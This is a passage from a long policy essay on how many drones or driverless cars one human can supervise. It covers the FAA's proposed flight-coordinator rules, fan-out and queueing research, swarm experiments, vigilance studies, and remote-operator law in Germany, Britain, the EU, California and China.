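A company may not even need a coordinator. As DroneXL explains, the proposal requires one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. If a manufacturer designed a drone to fly without one and the FAA accepted the design, nobody would have to monitor the flight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* doesn't mention this exception and describes both positions as required for companies doing higher-risk work. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".)

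The FAA's proposed rule sets no maximum number of drones per coordinator. Section 108.210(b) would prohibit assigning coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage, in emergencies as well as normal conditions, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, an aviation lawyer's summary (Nilsson, 2025). The Pilot Institute, a training company, says manufacturers would have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators in their instructions. The FAA would also individually evaluate plans to fly several drones at once.

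"Safely manage" is nearly as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" of judgment, but the requirement to include emergencies makes it more demanding. An operator cannot justify its ratio of drones to coordinators with evidence from uneventful flights alone. A thunderstorm or a mobile network failure can affect all 20 of a coordinator's drones within a minute. During a network failure, the coordinator may be unable to reach any of them, so the ratio is safe only if every drone can fly safely without the coordinator's help.

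Manufacturers know their drones best, but they have a reason to choose a high ratio of drones to coordinators, since a drone that needs less labour is easier to sell. The FAA could check their ratios against experience if it collected the right data. Under the proposal, companies would report losses of control or communication, unplanned landings, and malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area. They would also record who was assigned to each flight. The fact sheet doesn't list how many drones each coordinator was watching when something went wrong, how long the coordinator took to respond, or how often a coordinator prevented an accident. Without those figures, the FAA would find it hard to tell whether a ratio is safe or has avoided accidents by chance.

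The proposal also caps fleet sizes, but these caps don't limit a coordinator's workload or determine how many people must be watching. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones with a permit, the simpler form of approval. A company with a larger fleet would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight and often removes the cap.

### Responsibility without a pilot

The FAA calls this a "corporate responsibility model", in which the company must make sure that its flights are safe and its staff are competent. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis from the drone industry's main US association, ranks the proposal among the most important US regulatory steps ever taken for commercial drones.

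There is a good argument for holding the company responsible, because it chooses the drones, the routes, the staffing and the number of drones per coordinator. A coordinator who supervises 20 drones and has only three kinds of command decides very little. Calling that coordinator the pilot in command would put them in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

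The tracing condition, however, requires more than a legally responsible company, because one person has to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The supervisor could be that person, since the FAA would expect the supervisor to know the regulations, the company's policies and the requirements of each aircraft. But the manufacturer would provide the ratio and the limits of the automation, and the FAA would let the company judge whether its own supervisor is qualified. A company could meet the condition under these rules, but completing the required forms would not guarantee that it had.

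Critics focus on qualifications. In comments to the FAA reported by DroneXL (2025), the Pilot Institute pointed out that airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, need 200 hours of training and a certificate. It wants coordinators to hold a Part 107 certificate with an additional rating for autonomous flights out of sight. The institute sells pilot training, so it would gain from this, but the comparison is fair because both jobs involve monitoring several aircraft from a desk and recognising problems early.

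The drone industry is also divided over the change. DroneUp, a delivery company, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot because it considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that lacks the rigour of established safety jobs.

A certificate would help most with knowledge the coordinator can use, such as when to stop launching because a storm is approaching, and less when a drone gives the coordinator nothing to see and no time to act. Five hours with a particular model also seems very little time to learn how it fails, since a reliable drone will probably not fail during those hours. Simulated failures would be a better use of the time, consistent with Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's finding that people check an aid more carefully after experiencing its mistakes.

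### Europe and Canada keep the pilot

European Union law still gives each drone a remote pilot, but it defines the job to include monitoring the course of a drone that flies automatically, while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". A flight in which the pilot cannot intervene is called an *autonomous operation*, and EU rules exclude it from the "open" category of low-risk flights that need no prior approval. For riskier flights, the operator submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority, which can authorise one pilot to oversee several drones.

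In practice, a European remote pilot with ten automated drones may do much the same work as an American flight coordinator, but the minimum requirements differ. European rules require by default a person who can intervene "at any time" and treat operations without one as a special case, whereas the US proposal lets the manufacturer's instructions determine whether such a person is needed at all. No radio link can guarantee the ability to intervene at any time, so European operators need lost-link procedures too.

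Canada expanded its rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight in November 2025 and introduced new certifications for pilots and operators, as Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, notes in comments supporting the FAA's proposal. This suggests that a country can make these flights routine while keeping the role of pilot.

### Automated separation and the aircraft it cannot see

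Supporters of the FAA's approach argue that software keeps drones apart better than a person watching a screen. Before a flight, the operator shares which blocks of airspace the drone will use and when. An automated service compares this plan with everyone else's, and if it overlaps another, the operator changes the route or the time. During the flight, software checks whether each drone is keeping to its plan. Drones also receive the positions that crewed aircraft broadcast, mostly through ADS-B, and move out of the way automatically.

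The supporters are clearly right about this task. A fleet of 100 drones has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and only a computer can check all of them every second.

Furchtgott-Roth cites Zipline, a company that has delivered medical supplies by drone in several African countries and built up a good safety record. Zipline reports more than 100 million miles of autonomous flight without a serious injury. By a standard statistical rule, that puts the upper limit at about three serious injuries per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. But people supervise Zipline's flights, so the record cannot be used to determine how much of the safety is due to automation alone. Much of the flying was also in places with little low-altitude traffic.

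Drones currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108 rules, a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position would generally have to give way to a Part 108 drone. The exceptions are crewed aircraft using an airport or heliport, flying in the busiest controlled airspace around major airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. AOPA (2025), the main US association of private pilots, understands the proposal to also give drones priority near power lines, railways and similar structures, even over aircraft that broadcast.

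AOPA objects that pilots cannot avoid drones they cannot see. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which estimated that pilots near airports had far less than a 50% chance of spotting a small drone, and well under 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly. A rough calculation supports the objection. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. If a crop-spraying plane flying at 60 metres a second meets a drone coming towards it at 25, the gap closes at 85 metres a second. The pilot would need to spot the drone more than a kilometre away, where a drone one metre across looks about as big as a coarse grain of sand held at arm's length.

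The agricultural pilots' association NAAA argues in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that the proposal would "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. Spraying planes, rescue helicopters and power-line inspectors work at the heights where these drones would fly.

A human coordinator would be little help here, because if the drone has no sensor that can detect a silent aircraft, the aircraft won't appear on the coordinator's screen either. The system would fail the tracking condition however well the coordinator was trained, so the dispute is mostly about sensors. AOPA supports automated avoidance and wants the FAA to require every Part 108 drone to detect silent aircraft everywhere. The proposal already requires this around major airports and over the most densely populated areas. AOPA suspects the FAA didn't go further because of cost.

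The alternative is to require every crewed aircraft to broadcast, which DroneUp favours, although it too opposes giving drones priority over aircraft that don't. AOPA objects that at least 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system, but its own support for small portable transmitters, which balloon and glider pilots have been asking for, weakens this objection. AOPA's stronger objections are that the FAA has not finished specifying these devices and that any transmitter can fail. Some police and government aircraft are also allowed to fly without broadcasting, so a drone that can detect only broadcasts will always miss some aircraft.

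AOPA also points out that the proposal does not explicitly require drones to carry a receiver for traffic broadcasts. A company could instead collect the broadcasts on the ground and send them up over the control link, but the portable transmitters, as currently planned, reach only other aircraft and not ground stations. A drone that relied on ground-based data would also lose that data if its control link failed, just when no coordinator could help it. With an onboard receiver, the drone could still receive traffic data after losing the link.

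The FAA reopened public comment on broadcasting and right of way in January 2026, so this part of the proposal may well change. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for how to prevent collisions between crewed aircraft and drones.

Automation can also repeat a mistake across a fleet. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes. Debris fell into two nearby parking lots, but nobody was hurt. AOPA did not guess at the cause, but argued that two crashes into one obstacle suggested a systemic problem. A pilot who narrowly missed a crane would warn the next pilot. If drones share a map or a sensor with the same blind spot, the second will hit the crane too unless a person or a program stops it after the first crash.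 A coordinator with a few minutes and a command that holds every drone in the area could prevent the second crash, even without being able to fly any of them by hand.

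## How many machines one person can supervise

The FAA proposal would leave it to drone manufacturers to state how many drones one coordinator can watch. For more than 20 years, researchers have studied *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can supervise before performance falls. The simplest formula for fan-out gives large numbers, but later experiments have mostly produced lower ones. The largest swarms that one person has commanded are an exception, because their commanders made very few decisions about individual machines.

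### Neglect time and interaction time

The formula comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich at Brigham Young University. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its supervisor ignores it. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to get the robot working well again, including thinking time.

A robot that runs for NT and then needs attention for IT takes up a share IT ÷ (NT + IT) of its supervisor's time. Dividing the supervisor's whole time by this share gives the number of robots:

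**fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1**

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can operate at once. An ordinary car needs almost constant attention, so its fan-out is 1. If a drone can fly unattended for ten minutes (its neglect time) and each intervention takes one minute, its fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11.

Eleven such drones is a theoretical maximum, because the operator would have to work every second of the shift and the drones would have to need help exactly one after another. Studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that operators do significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the same person could supervise only seven drones.

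Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. Each of eight participants had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average. The participants competed for prize money because some people in earlier trials had collected their pay without really trying. The simplest type of robot stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and continued, and the third planned a path around nearby obstacles.

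| Type of robot | Average number active, many obstacles (35% density) | Average number active, fewer obstacles (22% density) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Better software more than tripled the fan-out, but fan-out also depended on the surroundings. With the path-planning robots, people kept almost twice as many moving when the maze had fewer obstacles. A ratio that a manufacturer establishes over open fields may therefore be much too high for a city. Higher speed lowered the fan-out, since a faster robot reaches its next problem sooner. When the simplest robots moved twice as fast, the average number of active robots fell from 2.5 to 1.2.

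Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone and timing how long they made progress. The figures were too high because real users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and often did not trust it to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long robots in use stayed active between commands.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built this observation into a new model. The model distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The first time sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. In their experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed in a different task that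 the new model is more accurate.

If the supervisor in the drone example expects trouble after four minutes instead of ten and checks each drone that often, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 5 instead of 11, even though the drones are as capable as before. Overestimating the drones is more dangerous, because a drone may then be in trouble for some time before anyone looks at it.

### Time spent waiting

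The simple formula assumes that help arrives as soon as a machine needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added two kinds of waiting. A machine may wait in a queue while the supervisor deals with another one, or it may wait because the supervisor has not noticed the problem. Their corrected formula is

**fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1**

If each kind of waiting takes one minute, the supervisor in the drone example can handle 10 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1) + 1, or about 4 drones, instead of 11. Once the supervisor notices a problem, any time spent working out what that drone has been doing counts as interaction time.

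Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when threats or targets changed. In most versions of the software, the operators also gave the commands to arm and fire. The four versions ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

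On average, an intervention took 82 seconds and drones that had to queue waited 35 seconds, but problems that the operator failed to notice lasted 264 seconds. A problem counted as unnoticed only when the operator was not busy with anything else, so these delays were failures of attention and not simply a result of having too much to do. The delays were longer when the mission needed more replanning.

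Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the software that fired unless the operator vetoed it, and largest with a version meant to reduce workload by warning of busy periods and recommending schedule changes. Users of that version became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real life, so the exact delays and percentages should not be applied to other systems. The more useful finding is that most of the waiting came from problems operators had not yet noticed. A company that measures only how long operators take to resolve the problems they are working on would miss this delay.

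### Commanding a swarm

These small numbers seem hard to reconcile with an exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. It was the last in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop swarms of drones and ground robots for use in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commanders and answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

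The commander used a virtual reality headset to see the robots in a model of the town. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in several phases, and the commander decided when to launch each phase. The commander could also order a *tactic*, such as surveying a building. Software normally chose which robots would carry it out, and the robots planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could call for their own replacements. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander's role to that of a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments.

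Commanding a swarm in this way takes far less attention than watching each member. Ordering ten drones to survey a building takes about as much thought as ordering three, so adding drones adds little interaction time. The commander's work increased when the robots acted less as a group. On 16 November, the team launched many robots at once for visitors, and some blocked each other. The commander then had to prepare new orders to get them moving.

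The researchers estimated workload every five seconds, partly from the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture. Of 12,181 estimates, 377, or about 3%, counted as overload. During the visitors' 35 minutes the share was 16%, and the longest continuous overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

There are several reasons to be careful with the headline figure of 100:

- Totals above 100 often included simulated vehicles. On 16 November the team had 91 real ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the team added 30 simulated ones.
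- The largest shift, with 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, had two commanders working together.
- Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years.
- Other people watched for safety in the field, changed batteries and managed the hardware.

The researchers also had to use an average from an existing model for visual workload, because the headset had no eye tracker. Their workload estimates therefore could not show moments when the commander had too much to look at, even though the job was done almost entirely through a display. Low workload also does not show that a commander would have noticed one robot doing something wrong.

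Some judgements were much easier in the exercise than they would be in war. Printed codes, designed for cameras to read easily, represented enemies, civilians and bombs. When a robot recognised a code, software looked up what it represented and triggered the response. Nobody had to decide whether a man on a roof was holding a rifle or a tool. The Predator crew over Uruzgan could not reliably make that kind of judgement about a single convoy.

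The OFFSET exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large group of machines, but it is weak evidence that the person can judge what each machine is doing. Directing the group may be enough for mapping a damaged town. In a swarm that attacks people, the commander would choose the place and the tactic, and software would make the individual decisions. The commander's role would be much like that of an operator who approves an area and a type of target.

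Adams argues that the results also support letting one person supervise large numbers of delivery drones, though she calls them a first step. The results are relevant to routine work such as launching, rerouting and recalling drones. But a supervisor who can recall all the drones with one command still has to deal with each blocked landing spot separately.

Soldiers were working with much smaller groups of drones in 2026. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes an Army unit with 11 drones and swarm software that let one operator fly three of them together.

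### Watching each drone

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could keep track of individual drones in a swarm. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. The viewers gave no commands, so the task measured only whether they could notice a change.

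The number of drones in the previous clip affected accuracy and reported workload. When the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next, people were less accurate than when its size stayed the same. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but after a small decrease people tended to report a higher workload than the new number of drones would normally cause.

The experiment was small, and real software could report a missing drone automatically. Still, the finding matters for shift changes and emergencies, when one supervisor may suddenly take over a colleague's machines. A person who copes well with a constant 16 drones may not cope as well just after going from 8 to 16. Companies that test their supervisor-to-machine ratios only with fleets of constant size would miss this problem.

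### Long stretches with nothing to do

The formula gives implausible results for very reliable machines. If a drone needs one minute of help every 100 hours, its fan-out is 6,001. But a person supervising 20 such drones would deal with a problem only once every five hours on average, and probably no one could pay close attention for that long.

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals on long watches. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

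People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even without a long wait. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage scans for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only one scan in a hundred did. A machine that seldom fails gives its supervisor less work, but the supervisor may also be more likely to miss each failure.

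Cummings and other colleagues later studied this kind of boredom in people supervising several simulated vehicles. In four-hour sessions, the vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted almost half the time. Yet one of the best performers was distracted for nearly a third of the session and did well by checking the vehicles at regular intervals. Constant attention may be an unrealistic demand. Regular checks could work better when problems develop slowly, but they would not help with a car that needs someone to brake within two seconds.

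*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of earlier research, concludes that both very low and very high workloads can harm performance. Adding machines can keep a bored supervisor busier, but it also increases the number that can fail together. Shorter shifts, or simulated faults that supervisors have to find, are safer ways to keep them alert.

An alarm reduces the need for vigilance if the software can recognise the problem. The supervisor can then read a book until the alarm sounds, and the main concern is how quickly they can understand the situation once it does. But an alarm doesn't help with faults the software fails to detect, and relying on it can lead to the errors of omission found in experiments on automation bias.

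### When several machines need help at once

Fan-out is an average, and an operator's average workload can be low even when some machines wait dangerously long for attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

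In the most demanding task, handling a test tube, each robot needed 42 seconds of help during a run of about 23 minutes. An operator helping ten robots would be busy for 31% of the run, regardless of when they needed help. No robot would wait if they all needed help at different times, but if they all needed it at once, the last would wait 9 × 42 seconds, or more than six minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell's formula takes queueing time as an input, but queueing time also grows with the number of machines that share the supervisor. The table uses the earlier example of drones that run for ten minutes and need one minute of help. It applies a standard queueing model in which both times are averages and vary randomly, and the supervisor notices every problem immediately.

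| Drones | Supervisor idle | Average wait for help | Longest wait if all need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% of the time | 19 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 41% | 51 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 11 | 16% | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 10 minutes |

With 11 drones, the number the simple formula gives, a drone that needs help waits on average about twice as long as the help itself takes. With four, waits are usually short, but the supervisor is idle almost two-thirds of the time. That idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager looking for savings would see it as waste.

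The middle columns assume that drones run into trouble independently. The last column shows the effect of a shared cause, such as a storm, a network failure or a faulty software update. In that case, the number of machines that one person can safely supervise depends on how long each machine can safely wait:

**safe number = safe waiting time ÷ IT + 1**

This is the original fan-out formula with safe waiting time in place of neglect time, and the two can give very different results. A drone may fly for hours without help, then have only 30 seconds to avoid a collision after something goes wrong. If each intervention takes one minute, the drone's ordinary fan-out would be in the hundreds, but the safe number would be one. Even a supervisor watching only that drone would be too slow to prevent the collision.

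Different requests from the same drone can also have very different safe waiting times. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, calculates fan-out from three kinds of intervention: launching drones after charging, replanning their routes, and taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS. On average, each drone needed one of these about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control lasted about 38 seconds, so if every intervention took that long, one person could handle about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. But a single average hides how much sooner a drone heading for a wall needs attention than a charged drone, which can sit on the ground for ten minutes at no risk.

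Companies can shorten ordinary queues by having supervisors share all the machines, so that whoever is free takes the next request. This works well for independent problems, because the supervisors are unlikely to all be busy at once. It helps much less when one failure stops many machines. If 20 people share 100 machines and all 100 stop together, each person still has five to deal with.

A longer safe waiting time helps in both situations. If a drone can land by itself in a clear field, its supervisor may have an hour to respond, and under the formula one person could supervise 61 drones even if all of them landed at once.

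## How road law defines the remote operator

A car that can stop safely by itself gives a remote operator time to respond, as does a drone that can land by itself, so road law bases the operator's duties on whether the car can do this. If the car drives itself and can stop without help, lawmakers require the operator only to approve manoeuvres, answer questions or switch the car off. If safety depends on the operator reacting at once, most lawmakers treat the operator as a driver, who can be prosecuted like any other. Germany has separate rules for the two roles.

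### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect on 28 July 2021 and allows driverless cars in approved areas. Each car must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate it from outside and authorise manoeuvres, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021) explains.

The role exists partly because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill with its official reasons, relies on a 2018 UN resolution to reconcile driverless cars with the convention. On this reading, a car may drive itself if a person can deactivate it from inside or from any distance outside. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving*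 (2024) sums up the design as "No driver" and "No remote driving", with technical supervision in line with the convention. Since 2022, under an amendment to the convention, an automated system that complies with national law and technical rules satisfies the driver requirement, so a person's ability to deactivate the car matters less for complying with the treaty than it did when Germany wrote the Act.

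Suppose a broken-down van blocks a lane next to a solid line. Under the bill, the car and the supervisor deal with it as follows:

1. The car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it brings itself to a safe stop.
2. It proposes a way past the van and sends the supervisor data for judging the proposal.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre or leaves the car where it is.
4. If the supervisor approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

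The supervisor can sometimes suggest a different manoeuvre, but the car must check it, and must reject it and stay safe if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. Other examples in the bill's explanatory memorandum include passing a traffic light that is stuck on red, but not sudden problems in moving traffic, which the car must always handle alone. The law therefore does not rely on the supervisor reacting within seconds, and it sets no maximum delay for the link. The car only has to leave enough time when it requests help.

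Supervisors do not have to watch continuously. The German government describes their job as responding to evident signals, and allows one person to supervise several vehicles if they can still perform their duties for each, but does not say how many. Supervisors must deactivate a vehicle when it indicates that this is necessary, so they may fail to act if the software does not detect its own error.

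The requirement that the car refuse dangerous instructions has a similar limit. In Austin, the Waymo car sent a query about whether the school bus had active signals and relied on the wrong answer. Under German law, the car would have had to check any manoeuvre that a supervisor specified, but the check would have protected the children only if the car had its own information contradicting the supervisor.

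The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the operating ordinance, last amended in May 2026, requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a licence for the type of vehicle and have no more than three penalty points. The US proposal for drones is less demanding and would require flight coordinators to have company training and five hours' experience with the model.

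However, the supervisor may use helpers, who need three years' professional experience with traffic or vehicles but no degree. Helpers who authorise manoeuvres need a driving licence. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year and end the training with a practical test that includes simulated faults. That test may do more than the supervisor's degree to help them catch bad proposals, since people check an aid more carefully after they have seen it fail. But because helpers can authorise manoeuvres, the person who approves one may not be the engineer whom the law names.

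The German federal government insists that the supervisor be a natural person so that a company's internal organisation does not interfere with the supervisor's duties. This brings the German role closer to the tracing condition than the FAA's corporate model for drones is. One person has to understand the technology and have personal duties, although a supervisor with many helpers and vehicles may know little about any particular decision.

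### Germany's remote driver

For four years, German law had no general framework for driving a car remotely. This changed on 1 December 2025, when the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, took effect. The ordinance is experimental and expires on 30 November 2030. A Berlin car-sharing service plans to use it to deliver rental cars to customers' doors, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

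The ordinance makes a person who steers a car remotely its legal driver for as long as they are steering or are supposed to be. They therefore remain the driver if they walk away from the controls when they should be steering. The rules for remote drivers differ from those for technical supervisors on almost every point.

| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Engineering or technician's qualification, manufacturer's training, driving licence | Aged 21 or over, licence held for three years, special training, health standards for passenger transport |
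| Location | Any distance | In Germany, at a fixed workstation |
| Permitted delay | No figure | 0.2 seconds round trip; above that, the car must slow down |
| Number of vehicles | Several, with no fixed limit | One at a time |
| Power to stop | Can deactivate the car at any time | Brakes, plus an emergency switch |
| Civil liability | Keeper normally answers for the supervisor's fault and must insure the supervisor | Vehicle's insurance must cover the driver |

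The delay rule adds the time from camera to screen to the time from the controls to the car's brakes or steering. If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the workstation warns the driver and displays a lower speed, which the driver must reach safely:

**new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds**

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 2.8 metres before a command based on the picture can take effect. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the speed drops to 40 km/h to keep that distance the same. The total stopping distance gets shorter, because the car also travels less far at 40 km/h while the driver reacts and brakes. Anyone who tried to drive over a link with a half-second round trip, like the one estimated earlier for Waymo's overseas centres, would have to slow to 20 km/h.

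The calculation starts again once the car has reached the new speed. If the rule is read literally, a delay that stays at 0.25 seconds slows the car from 50 km/h to 40, then 32, then 26, and eventually to a crawl. This is a sensible default, but it works only if the delay grows gradually. If the delay jumps to a full second at 50 km/h, the car travels almost 14 metres before the driver can influence it. Under the ordinance, safety then depends on emergency braking and the car's ability to stop by itself.

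The Bundesministerium für Verkehr also regulates what the driver must be able to see and hear. A remotely driven passenger car needs a forward view of 210 degrees, and the workstation must play sounds from around the car, which the driver can't switch off. Drivers take a breath test before their shift. The workstation monitors their attention, and if they ignore its warnings or leave their seat, the car must stop by itself. The speed limit is 80 km/h. These rules come much closer than the rules for supervisors to fully describing what a person needs to control a machine from a distance.

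Lawyers still see problems. Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a law firm's analysis, notes that Germany's transport ministers had already called the legal basis unsuitable in October 2024. Some ordinary driver's duties, such as putting out a warning triangle after a breakdown and waiting at the scene of an accident, also make little sense at a distance, and the ordinance does not explain how someone in a control room should perform them. Liability for technical failures is unsettled too.

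The remote driver must be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, so a private owner can't hire one from an outside service. Bird & Bird treats this as an obstacle to useful businesses. But the rule has an advantage for control, because the same company trains and schedules the drivers, maintains the cars, and must insure both.

### The British line between advice and driving

British law does not expressly require a driver to be inside the car. *Remote Driving* (2023), advice from the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, found that older rules leave the legality of remote driving unclear. One rule requires a driver to have "proper control" and a full view of the road, but does not specify whether a video image is enough.

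The Law Commission defines a remote driver the same way the British standards body does. The definition includes someone who only brakes or only watches in order to intervene immediately, and anyone who does part of the driving becomes responsible for all of it.

A remote assistant who only gives information or advice isn't a driver, but the distinction is harder to draw when the assistant orders a stop. According to the Law Commission, the assistant is not driving if the car changes lane and pulls in on its own at the next opportunity. If the car just brakes in its lane, the assistant is driving because they have controlled its speed.

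Pressing the same button can therefore have different legal consequences in two cars. The assistant with the less capable car would become a driver, with much greater criminal liability, and might hesitate to press it for that reason. The Law Commission acknowledged that the distinction was a matter of fact and degree. It wanted victims to receive compensation in either case, and one regulatory scheme to cover companies that use both kinds of staff. These measures would remove much of the uncertainty for victims and regulators, but less for the assistant.

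The French Ministry for Transportation's methodological paper *Automated road transport systems* (2024) explains that a *remote intervention operator* may order a car to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre. The automated system continues to do all the driving, even if the order overrides the car's own choice. An order to stop in the lane could therefore make a person a driver under the British advice but not under the French approach. The French approach gives operators less reason to hesitate, but makes it easier to overlook how much an order can affect safety. France requires the operator to hold a driving licence for the category of vehicle.

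The Law Commission wanted each company to submit a safety case covering its network, workstations, training and rest periods, and what the car would do if the link failed. It did not propose a maximum delay for the link. According to its *Remote driving* page, it recommended a ban in the short term on remote driving beyond line of sight unless a safety driver is in the car or the government has issued a special order for the vehicle. It also advised against allowing remote driving from abroad until international agreements are in place, according to Digital Policy Alert. A British court would find it hard to hold a driver in another country to account.

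The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then gave Britain a framework for self-driving cars. Under the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving, so the Law Commission's test also determines what counts as self-driving. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. On journeys where nobody aboard can take over, a *licensed operator* must detect and deal with problems.

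The licensed operator is a company, not the person at the screen. The Act leaves detailed requirements for the company's staff and equipment to regulations, and does not itself set how many cars each person may supervise. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots earlier.

### Rules in the EU, California and China

EU approval rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles prohibit the remote intervention operator from driving. If a design relies on the operator for safety, the car must show them its interior and surroundings, let passengers call them, and let the operator open the powered doors. The recorder must also store the car's requests and the operator's inputs. The French Ministry for Transportation lists these requirements, which concern what the operator can know and do more than how many cars they supervise.

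UN Regulation No. 157, in use since 2021, covers automated lane keeping with a driver in the seat. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. That is far longer than the roughly two seconds a remote driver might have to avoid an obstacle.

California has concentrated on emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required driverless car companies to staff an emergency telephone line and give police and firefighters at the car a two-way voice link to a remote person. When officials order an area cleared, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This requires control over the whole fleet, which nobody could exercise by steering cars one at a time. The law also lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

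Under guidelines China's transport ministry issued in December 2023, fully automated taxis in designated areas may, with the city's consent, use remote safety staff instead of someone aboard, with at least one person for every three cars. The ratio is easy to check and prevents extreme understaffing, but it doesn't account for how often the cars need help or how long they can safely wait. If one person's three cars stop at once and each needs two minutes of help, the last waits four minutes, which is harmless in a parking bay but dangerous on a level crossing.

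Separating remote operation from fleet monitoring may matter as much as the ratio of operators to vehicles. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) assign one vehicle at a time to a remote operator and fleet-wide monitoring to a separate fleet manager. They cite research for the claim that one person cannot do both jobs at once because each requires a detailed picture of the situation. A company could meet a one-to-three ratio and still give the same person both jobs.

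### The minimal risk condition

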